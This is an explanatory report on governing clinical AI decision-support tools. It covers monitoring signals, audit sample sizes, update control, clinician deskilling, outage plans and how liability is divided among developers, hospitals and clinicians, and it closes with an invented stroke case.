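Feedback has to give clinicians comparisons they can't make from their own patients. It should report whether the tool's output was right, because a patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. It also has to cover advice that clinicians rejected and a random sample of patients the tool did not flag.

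The hospital should combine cases from many users. A doctor who sees 50 outputs a month from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time will see about one error a month and may not recognise it. Across a department of 40 such doctors, there will be about 40 errors a month, which is enough to look for patterns.

A useful monthly report to a ward might include a summary like this one, with invented numbers: "Of 100 alerts we checked, 80 were right and you followed 60 of those. You also followed 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and in 7 of those 8 the blood result was more than two days old." The detail about old blood results is the most valuable because staff learn from it what to look for next time, which they couldn't learn from an accuracy figure alone.

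Penda's feedback had the narrower purpose of getting clinicians to act on alerts. It showed them how often they left alerts unresolved, and teaching sessions used real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. This was a sensible response to clinicians ignoring good advice, but it encouraged them to agree with the tool whether or not it was right. Physicians found no treatment error in about 32% of the visits that ended with a red treatment alert. A clinician determined to leave no alerts unresolved would probably change some correct decisions. Measuring how often clinicians ignore correct alerts and follow wrong ones would avoid this problem, although someone would first have to check a sample of alerts.

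### Signals to monitor

Most of the data that a hospital can collect cheaply after release describes what users did, without showing whether they were right.

| Signal | A rise may mean | A fall may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Worse outputs, or less trust in good ones | Better outputs, or less checking | It counts correct and mistaken overrides together |
| Drafts signed unedited | Better drafts, or less reading | Worse drafts, or more changes of style | A careful reader also leaves a correct draft unchanged |
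| Time to accept | More careful checks, harder cases or interruptions | Practice, a clearer screen or no checking | The screen may be open while nobody is reading it |
| Serious errors in expert audits | A worse tool or weaker review | A better tool or stronger review | A change of auditors or a sample that isn't random can have the same effect |
| Accuracy in a subgroup | A better fit, or easier cases | New equipment, or patients unlike those in the training data | Results for small groups vary a lot by chance |
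| Incident reports | More harm, or more willingness to report it | Less harm, or staff who have given up reporting | Nobody reports an error that nobody noticed |

The signals are more informative together. Suppose the override rate falls from 12% to 6%. If audits show that the tool's error rate has also halved, the fall is probably good news. If the error rate hasn't changed, staff are probably checking less, and the hospital should repeat the seeded-error test.

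To interpret changes in a tool's results, auditors need to examine its outputs both before and after users review them. A hospital that audits only signed notes can't tell whether a change, such as an increase in errors, came from the AI scribe or from the doctors.

Users' own ratings are a weak substitute for an audit. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot in Hawaii in which 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes with an AI scribe. The clinicians checked their own notes and rated 494 of them. They gave 86.6% one of the top two scores for accuracy and left 21.1% unedited, somewhat more than in the UC Davis pilot. Harvey and colleagues relied on this self-checking to judge whether the notes were safe.

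The same pilot shows how far impressions can differ from measurements. The share of clinicians who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. But in the software logs, which Harvey and colleagues analysed only for frequent users, after-hours work fell from about 27 to 24 minutes a day, and the change was not statistically significant. The scribe company deleted recordings after 30 days, so any audit that used them would have had to start within a month.

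Incident reports should include errors that staff caught in time. If pharmacists correct the same wrong dose five times in a week, no patient has been harmed, but the sixth error may reach one. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* explains that the EU's medical device law requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in incidents, even non-serious ones. Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to monitor high-risk systems, retain the logs they control and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

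### How many outputs to audit

Suppose 5% of a tool's outputs contained a serious error at launch, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 10%. Auditors examine *n* randomly chosen outputs. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it has happened. If *p₀* is the old error rate and *p₁* the new one, the approximate number needed is

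$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. To detect a rise in the rate from 0.05 to 0.10, *n* is about 150 outputs, and detecting a smaller change takes many more.

| Change in serious errors | Outputs to audit |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 540 |
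| 5% to 6% | 3,100 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 |

Because auditors count whole errors, the hospital can't hit both targets exactly with 150 outputs. If it raises the alarm at 12 or more serious errors, it has an 83% chance of detecting the rise and a 7% risk of a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 13 lowers these to 75% and 4%. Even then, with a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is nearly 40%. The hospital should therefore respond to an alarm by checking a second sample straight away, and suspend the tool in the meantime if the errors could kill someone.

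The calculation treats the original 5% as known. If that figure also comes from a sample, the hospital needs about 340 outputs from before the suspected change and 340 from after it. It also needs the full number for each subgroup. A random sample of 150 outputs might include only 20 from patients over 80, too few to detect a doubling of errors in that group.

Auditors also disagree with each other. When two physicians rated the same Penda record, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error scored 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When a hospital changes auditors, the measured error rate may therefore change even if the tool performs the same. The hospital should keep a set of example cases with agreed ratings, have two people rate each output independently, and settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. If each rating took ten minutes (an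 invented figure), two auditors would need 50 hours in total to rate 150 outputs.

### Controlling updates

An update can make all of these measurements out of date. AI Consult gives written instructions to a general-purpose model, so developers can switch to a better model without rebuilding the tool. However, the error rates and users' habits that Penda measured would be those of the old model. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

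Changes to settings need the same control as changes to the model. During the trial, an error in the record system's configuration temporarily gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. In an ordinary clinic, a similar mistake could give untrained staff access to a tool or change an alert threshold without anyone noticing.

The screen should show the version number and a short note on what changed, such as "Changed 4 May: now uses lactate results". The hospital should also store the version number with each output. Otherwise, an audit may average outputs from two versions and give a result that isn't accurate for either version.

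Before switching versions, the hospital can run the new one silently beside the old one on the same patients. Experts then need to read only the cases where the two disagree. For example, if the versions give different yes-or-no answers for 120 of 2,000 patients, and the new one is right in 80 of these cases and the old one in 40, the update removes 80 errors and adds 40 that staff may never have seen before. Those 40 cases are useful for training and for repeating the seeded-error test, which needs new cases each time because people remember the old ones.

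A vendor may build its tool on another company's language model, and that company may alter or retire the model without warning while the tool's name and screen stay the same. The hospital's contract should identify the exact model version, require notice before any change, and let the hospital delay the change or return to the old version. The hospital can also run the same few dozen test cases every week and compare the answers with stored ones. Language models can word their answers differently from one run to the next, so the hospital first has to measure how much variation is normal.

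In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

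Such a plan suits a change that the manufacturer can describe precisely, such as retraining a sepsis model on newer data and releasing it only if it reaches a set accuracy in every age group. It is much harder to write a plan for replacing a language model with a successor that doesn't exist yet. A hospital should ask to see the relevant parts of the plan and check whether the tests include users. Decision-support software that the FDA does not regulate as a device doesn't need a plan, so the contract matters even more.

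European rules on this are less settled. The analysis of the AI Act and the medical device law found that both require manufacturers to manage changes, but that guidance on system updates is limited.

### Whether people lose the skill to work unaided

People who use a tool every day may get worse at doing the task without it, which also makes them worse at checking the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. An important measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

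A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to mark possible polyps. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 of these examinations, and their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

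The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. Both are plausible, because the study compared autumn with winter during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the examinations took place between September 2021 and March 2022. In a published reply to letters about the study, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

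In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice is not always harmful. If a tool reliably finds polyps, endoscopists can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each one. The danger comes when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills people need if the tool fails or misleads them. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on. They take this to mean that the endoscopists were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching.

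Newer studies are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
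|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study therefore weakens the case for a large and general loss of skill without ruling it out.

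The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their detection when they worked without AI. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while those with low detection rates did not change. The study was done at one centre, and the team included developers of the AI system.

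### Practice without the tool and plans for outages

The evidence on colonoscopy is too mixed to predict how much skill staff will lose with another tool, so a hospital should measure this itself. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. The audit has to cover a whole department, because many endoscopists would do too few examinations without AI in a year. By the same formula as before, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 330 unaided examinations.

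If a tool helps patients, practising without it on real patients may harm them. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in more examinations with AI, so they might miss some polyps if they worked without it for a day. They could instead practise on recorded examinations, or on patients with an experienced colleague watching. Experienced endoscopists' detection did not improve with AI, so they could do some of their ordinary work without it at little apparent risk.

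Practice also prepares staff for outages. A partial failure is harder to handle than a complete one, because staff may not notice it. If the laboratory feed stops but a sepsis tool keeps calculating scores from yesterday's results, the screen looks normal. The tool should display the time of its latest data and switch to a "not working" message when the data is too old.

The outage plan should state who takes over the work, what they use instead and which patients come first. Once the tool is running again, someone has to review the patients it missed during the outage. The hospital can rehearse by switching the tool off on an ordinary weekday, with extra staff available, to check whether people still know which observations to make and where to find the forms.

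The hardest part is keeping enough staff to work without the tool. Suppose a screening service lets AI clear 600 of its 1,000 weekly mammograms and cuts its radiologists' hours to match. After a two-week outage, 1,200 women would be waiting for results because the service wouldn't have the staff to read their mammograms. It could arrange cover with neighbouring hospitals or keep some spare reading time, though both would reduce the savings expected from the tool. Without such an arrangement, the service can't easily withdraw a faulty tool, even when its own condition for doing so is met, because that would leave 600 women a week without results.

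## Dividing responsibility among users, hospitals and developers

Even a well-run tool will eventually contribute to someone's injury. When that happens, the developer, the hospital and the doctor should each answer for what they could have done to prevent it. The developer controls what the screen shows, the hospital controls how many patients a doctor sees in a morning, and the doctor decides whether to accept the output.

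The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, took a similar view in a framework released on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA advises basing each participant's accountability on their authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

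One party may know about a risk that another controls. For example, a developer may know that its tool misreads images from one make of scanner, but the hospital chooses its own scanners. The developer should answer for whether it warned the hospital, and the hospital should answer for how it responded.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for an automated system's failure, even though the operator could have done little to prevent it. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

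In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) fear that clinicians will bear legal liability that would otherwise fall on everyone else involved in an AI tool. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares his own interest as "a potential liability sink". For example, a doctor may not know that a tool that recommends diabetes treatment is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but NHS guidance says the doctor may still be legally accountable for the decision.

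Lawton and colleagues compare the doctor to a driver who must take over from a self-driving system. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. The driver had no time to react but would probably still be liable in countries such as the UK. A doctor who has two minutes to check a summary of a 200-page record is in a similar position.

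Clinicians involved in a serious error often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake can help them recover, but Lawton and colleagues point out that this is difficult if nobody can explain what the AI did.

Patients still have a good reason to want a named clinician to be responsible. If a developer, a purchasing committee and a doctor share responsibility, each can blame the others. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, warns that this could make it harder for injured patients to sue. A named clinician at least gives the patient someone who must explain the decision. A framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society likewise keeps physicians responsible for decisions that fit the patient's goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework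 for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

These positions are compatible if answerability and liability stay separate. A doctor can owe the patient an explanation without being the only person at fault or the one who pays. But the doctor can only explain what they know. If they had no way to check the tool's output, the hospital and the developer have to explain why they put the doctor in that position.

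Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the tool could predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, rather than recommend insulin. The doctor and patient could then discuss the options. They argue that doctors could more comfortably accept liability for a decision they had made themselves. That seems right about the choice between treatments, but a doctor may find a predicted risk of a heart attack no easier to check than a recommendation, so the developer should still answer for the accuracy of the prediction.

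### What each party owes and what it needs

It is unfair to give someone a duty without the authority or information to carry it out. The table sets out a reasonable division of duties.

| Party | Duties | Authority needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test whether users catch wrong outputs, disclose weaknesses, correct faults | To withdraw a faulty version from every customer | Error reports and audit results from hospitals |
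| Hospital | Choose the tool and its settings, test it locally, provide time for checks, monitor it | To delay an update or switch the tool off | Test results, error rates by patient group, notice of changes, logs |
| Clinician | Check outputs where a check is possible, decide, explain the decision, report errors | To reject an output, and to take longer when a case needs it | The patient's record, the source and date of each input, the tool's known weaknesses |

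The clinician's authority to take longer is the easiest requirement to overlook. If a hospital tells doctors to check every output but books patients every eight minutes, it should answer for the checks they skip, because it has not given them enough time.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* uses the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice about a tool's purpose, threshold, patients or priorities that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying. Suppose a sepsis tool arrives with a default threshold at which it misses 40% of cases. The developer expects each hospital to adjust the default, the hospital assumes the developer chose it carefully, and the nurses assume a committee approved it. If a patient dies because the tool gave no alert, nobody can tell the family why missing 40% of cases was acceptable. To avoid this, a hospital can record, before the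 tool goes live, who chose each important setting and why.

### A record of the decision

After an injury, people may disagree about what the tool recommended and what the doctor could see. The hospital needs a record made when the doctor used the tool, because the tool may give a different answer if someone runs the case again.

| What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Version of the tool and its settings | Whether other hospitals have seen the same fault |
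| Inputs, with their dates | Whether the tool used old or incorrect data |
| Output exactly as displayed | What the user could see without clicking |
| Evidence the user opened | Which checks the user made on the screen |
| The user's action, its time and any reason given | What the user decided and on what grounds |

The saved record of a recommendation should show what the screen looked like, as well as the score or text. If the doctor had to click to see the date of a blood result, that affects how much blame the doctor deserves, and the hospital can establish it only if it knows how the screen presented the result.

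Records like this help people learn from errors. One accepted error may look like carelessness, but if the records show 30 doctors accepting the same error, the screen's design is a likely cause. The records can also protect clinicians. A radiologist who recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can prove it, and a doctor who recorded a reason for rejecting advice doesn't have to remember it years later.

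Clinicians also have reasons to worry about logs of how they use these tools. A manager could rank doctors by how many seconds they spend on each output or how many source links they open. Doctors would soon learn to open links without reading them, and the log would become useless for finding real problems. The log is also incomplete, because a doctor who opened nothing may have confirmed the result by questioning or examining the patient.

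A lawyer can also use the record against the doctor. It would be damaging in court if it showed, for example, that the doctor accepted an output after eight seconds without opening the evidence, or dismissed an AI warning. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently keep AI findings on archived images. The review also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

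Hospitals should keep the record anyway, because without it neither the patient nor the doctor can show what happened, but they should restrict its use. Staff who monitor the tool can work with data that doesn't identify individual clinicians. Hospitals could allow access to a named clinician's record only after an incident, a complaint or a legal claim, and could rule out using click counts to set pay or rank staff. Before the tool goes live, they should tell staff that a court could still order disclosure.

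The record should last as long as the medical record it relates to. The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but in England an injured patient usually has three years from learning of the injury to bring a claim. A hospital that followed only the EU minimum could delete the evidence before anyone asked for it.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

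In experiments with mock jurors, rejecting an AI's advice seems to carry more legal risk for doctors than following it, although doctors often fear that following it will get them sued.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 US adults with lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and in the other a chest abnormality in a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

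| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned its error rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it. If the AI had missed it too, this protected the radiologist only slightly, unless jurors also knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic when they don't know its error rates. Error rates also softened jurors' judgements when the AI had found the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A hospital should therefore keep the error rates of each version of the AI with its decision records.

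In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, with 282 participants. This time the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had dismissed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, about 75% of participants found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Penn State, where one of the researchers works, presents this as evidence that how clinicians fit AI into their work affects how people judge their liability.

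Jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan twice and missed the abnormality both times, perhaps because reading twice seems more careful. A hospital might adopt double reading for this reason alone, but more than half of participants still found against the radiologist. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

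The pattern extends beyond radiology and the United States. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in treating a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, the doctor gave that dose or the other one, and the patient was then harmed. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

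| Participants | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public (1,202) | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public (1,358) | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians (248) | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every row, respondents judged the same dose with the same bad outcome more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among the US public, for the standard dose among the German public, and for the non-standard dose among German physicians. The physicians' judgments matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion on the standard of care often decides the case. The US results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia,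 Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested the same scenario on 2,000 adults.

The differences were all less than one point, and every average was above the middle of the scale. A rating of 4.74 does not mean that a jury would find the doctor negligent.

Studies with simulated jurors can show how one fact changes people's judgement when everything else stays the same, but they can't predict how often doctors will lose real cases. Real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. The simulated jurors also knew, as real jurors do, that the patient had been harmed, so they judged disagreement with the AI only in a case where it had ended badly. If a radiologist correctly dismisses 500 false alarms and then dismisses a real one, a jury will hear only about the real one, because the other 500 patients have no reason to sue.

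Fear of liability may affect care even if few cases reach court. Most of the patients whom the sepsis models flagged did not have sepsis, but a doctor who sees every dismissed alert as a legal risk may treat every flagged patient. The fear would then discourage doctors from using the independent judgement that hospitals rely on to catch the tool's errors.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many clinical tools, to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

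The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone is a weak protection. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a maker could provide every control on the list without knowing whether users notice when they need them.

Article 26 covers hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a hospital must monitor the system, keep logs, follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to the conditions for a real check, but they don't mention time, which a hospital that takes "support" seriously would include. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

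These duties don't apply yet because they were postponed in July. The deadline, which Dennstädt and colleagues gave as August 2026, is now 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready in a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

The AI Act regulates systems and sets penalties for violations, but injured patients have to seek compensation under other laws. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient harmed by defective software will therefore be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence.

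### Who pays in the UK

Patients in England and Wales have a harder time suing a software maker. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent. But software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks the Act would cover AI inside a smart fridge but generally not standalone AI. She adds that the law isn't entirely settled and that the Law Commission plans to review it.

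Even where the Act applies, it is poorly suited to AI. Courts judge whether a product was defective when the producer supplied it, so they don't consider later updates. The producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Proving a defect in an opaque model requires expensive experts.

Patients are therefore more likely to claim negligence against the clinician. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability), so the hospital usually pays. Lawton and colleagues stress that the court must still find the clinician at fault first. A patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but a claim based on the clinician's negligence requires less evidence.

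A clinician or hospital that loses a case brought by a patient can ask the developer to contribute to the compensation under a 1978 law. They must prove that the developer was also liable for the injury, which is the same problem the patient faced, and their contract with the developer may exclude such a claim.

Phillips defends negligence law as flexible. A court can look at everyone's conduct, including a purchasing team that never assessed the tool and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. But there are hardly any decided cases on medical AI, so nobody knows what standard courts will apply. Courts do consider guidance from professional bodies. Guidance that specified what a reasonable doctor must check, and how much time that takes, could protect both patients and doctors.

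### Who pays in the United States

US malpractice law is mostly state law, but the basic requirements are similar across states. The patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care and failed to meet the standard expected of a competent physician, and that this failure caused the injury. Each side usually hires experts, and a jury decides between them.

The standard can change as practice changes. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that it may come to include AI, and a doctor who ignored a widely used tool might then have to justify that decision. States generally expect licensed professionals to remain accountable for care that AI supports, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). Pitts and Hennessy's *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (2026) explains that California's new laws also make hospitals and clinics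 answerable for how AI behaves in patient care.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama result may therefore not be typical, but hospitals should still read their licences with it in mind.

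Leaving the decision to the doctor can also help a developer keep its software outside the FDA's device rules.

### Contracts and indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A contract might require the supplier to cover the hospital's losses if the software injures a patient, or it might require the hospital to cover the supplier's. These clauses can do more to determine who pays than a court's finding of fault.

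Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay £2 million, and everyone agrees that the software caused half of the harm. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's licence fee of £80,000, the hospital pays £1.92 million. The supplier then has little financial reason to fix the screen that misled the doctor. (These figures are invented.)

A hospital should ask the supplier to cover injuries caused by defects, undisclosed weaknesses and changes made without notice. In return, the hospital can reasonably cover injuries caused by its own decisions, such as using a tool designed for adults on children or ignoring a recall. It should also check that the supplier has enough insurance to meet the indemnity, because a bankrupt supplier could pay little of it.

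A contract clause such as "The clinician must verify all outputs" could make the hospital responsible for every error, including those that clinicians cannot detect. The contract should list the checks that the supplier expects, the evidence users will have for them, and the share of errors that users caught in testing. It should also require the supplier to hand over logs and test results after an injury.

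### Proposals to shift liability

In late October 2026, the AMA went beyond its general principle with a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA also criticises contracts that make others cover the vendor's losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). It argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they control so little of how organisations build and introduce the tools, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

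In November, the AMA called for laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim lists the main demands:

- Physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Organisations that require physicians to use a particular tool should be responsible for harm from its errors.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

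The AMA also wants to protect physicians who decline to use a tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. This would counteract the penalty that mock jurors impose for disagreeing with AI. But the protection should cover only reasoned disagreement. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning without looking at the patient has been careless, whether the warning came from software or a nurse.

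Much would also depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell physicians to verify every output, a physician who missed an error arguably did not use the tool as intended and would lose the protection. Developers could then keep liability where it is now by adding such an instruction to the manual. A better law would protect physicians who made the checks that were feasible with the time and evidence they had.

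Medical Protection, a UK organisation that supports doctors facing claims, published similar concerns in June 2026. It says clinicians could be "left in a bind", because they risk a negligence claim whether they reject good advice or follow bad advice. It wants Parliament to close the gap in product liability law, as Phillips explains.

Both organisations represent doctors and, unsurprisingly, want others to carry more of the risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take the lead in monitoring performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the US trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluation and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position on regulation leaves open who should compensate patients.

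Developers can reasonably object to taking all the liability. They don't control staffing, and a hospital may use a tool on the wrong patients or ignore its warnings. A developer that had to pay for every injury would raise its prices or avoid high-risk patients, including some who could benefit most. These are good reasons to share liability, but they do little to justify a licence that leaves all of it to the doctor.

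Some developers accept more responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images, welcomed an American Medical Association recommendation that developers of autonomous AI take on liability. Accepting liability is easier when no doctor is involved in the reading, and it also helps sell the product. Some developers can therefore be more willing to answer for a tool that works alone than for one that a doctor is supposed to check.

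Moving liability to developers could hurt patients if they had to pursue the developer themselves. The developer may be abroad or insolvent, and the patient would need to prove what went wrong inside the software. A better arrangement would let the patient claim from the hospital, which would then recover a share from the developer. Lawton and colleagues describe another proposal, in which clinicians and developers pay into a joint insurance scheme. Insurers would need data on error rates to set premiums, which would give both groups a reason to collect it.

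### A wrong output in a busy clinic

In an invented case, an outpatient clinic in England uses the tool that advises doctors to stop anticoagulants. On 2 March, the developer releases a new version that reads kidney results only from the hospital's own laboratory, and describes the change in the release note as "improved laboratory integration". The hospital installs the update overnight without rerunning its test cases. On 17 March, a pharmacist reports that the tool has used an old kidney result for one patient, but a week later nobody has read the report.

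On 24 March, a clinic is running 50 minutes late. A doctor sees a 74-year-old man who takes an anticoagulant because his irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. The screen shows "Kidney clearance 26: stop anticoagulant". That result dates from July, when he was in hospital with severe dehydration, but the screen shows the date only if someone opens the source link. A test at his family doctor's in February gave 61, which the clinic doctor could have found in the shared record. The clinic doctor accepts the recommendation after eight seconds without opening the link or the record, and the man has a stroke ten days later.

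The doctor has to explain why she stopped an important drug without checking the date of the result. She had the authority to refuse, and one click would have shown her that the result was eight months old. She could also have asked the patient whether he'd had a blood test recently. The delay in the clinic helps explain her mistake, but stopping this drug was serious enough to justify another minute.

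The hospital has more to answer for. It installed an update without testing it, left a report of the same fault unread for a week, and booked too many patients for doctors to check the tool's advice properly. Its managers knew or could have known all of this, and the doctor could not have changed most of it that morning.

The developer must explain why it hid the date of the results and described a change in the tool's data so vaguely. It should also have to produce its usability tests. If 12 of 15 doctors in those tests accepted recommendations based on old results, the developer knew that doctors' review was a poor safeguard against this error. If it never tested such a recommendation, it had no basis for relying on their review.

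The patient would probably sue the hospital for both the doctor's negligence and its own. He would have to show that he probably wouldn't have had the stroke if he had stayed on the drug. If the drug prevents two in three strokes in patients like him, then two of every three such patients who have a stroke after stopping it would have avoided the stroke by continuing. The chance that stopping the drug caused his stroke would therefore be about 67%, which is above the 50% threshold in English civil courts. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the developer, subject to any limit the hospital had accepted in their contract.

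Small changes to the facts would shift the responsibility. If the screen had said "Kidney clearance 26, eight months ago" in large type, the doctor would be much more responsible and the developer much less. If the February result had been in a system she couldn't open, she could still have noticed that the July result was old and ordered a new test, but she couldn't have known that his kidneys had recovered.

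The patient should not have to work any of this out. The doctor can tell him that she relied on an old result and should have checked it. The hospital can use the decision record to explain why the tool used that result, who else it affected, and what has changed since. The hospital should also contact every other patient whose anticoagulant was stopped on the tool's advice after 2 March.
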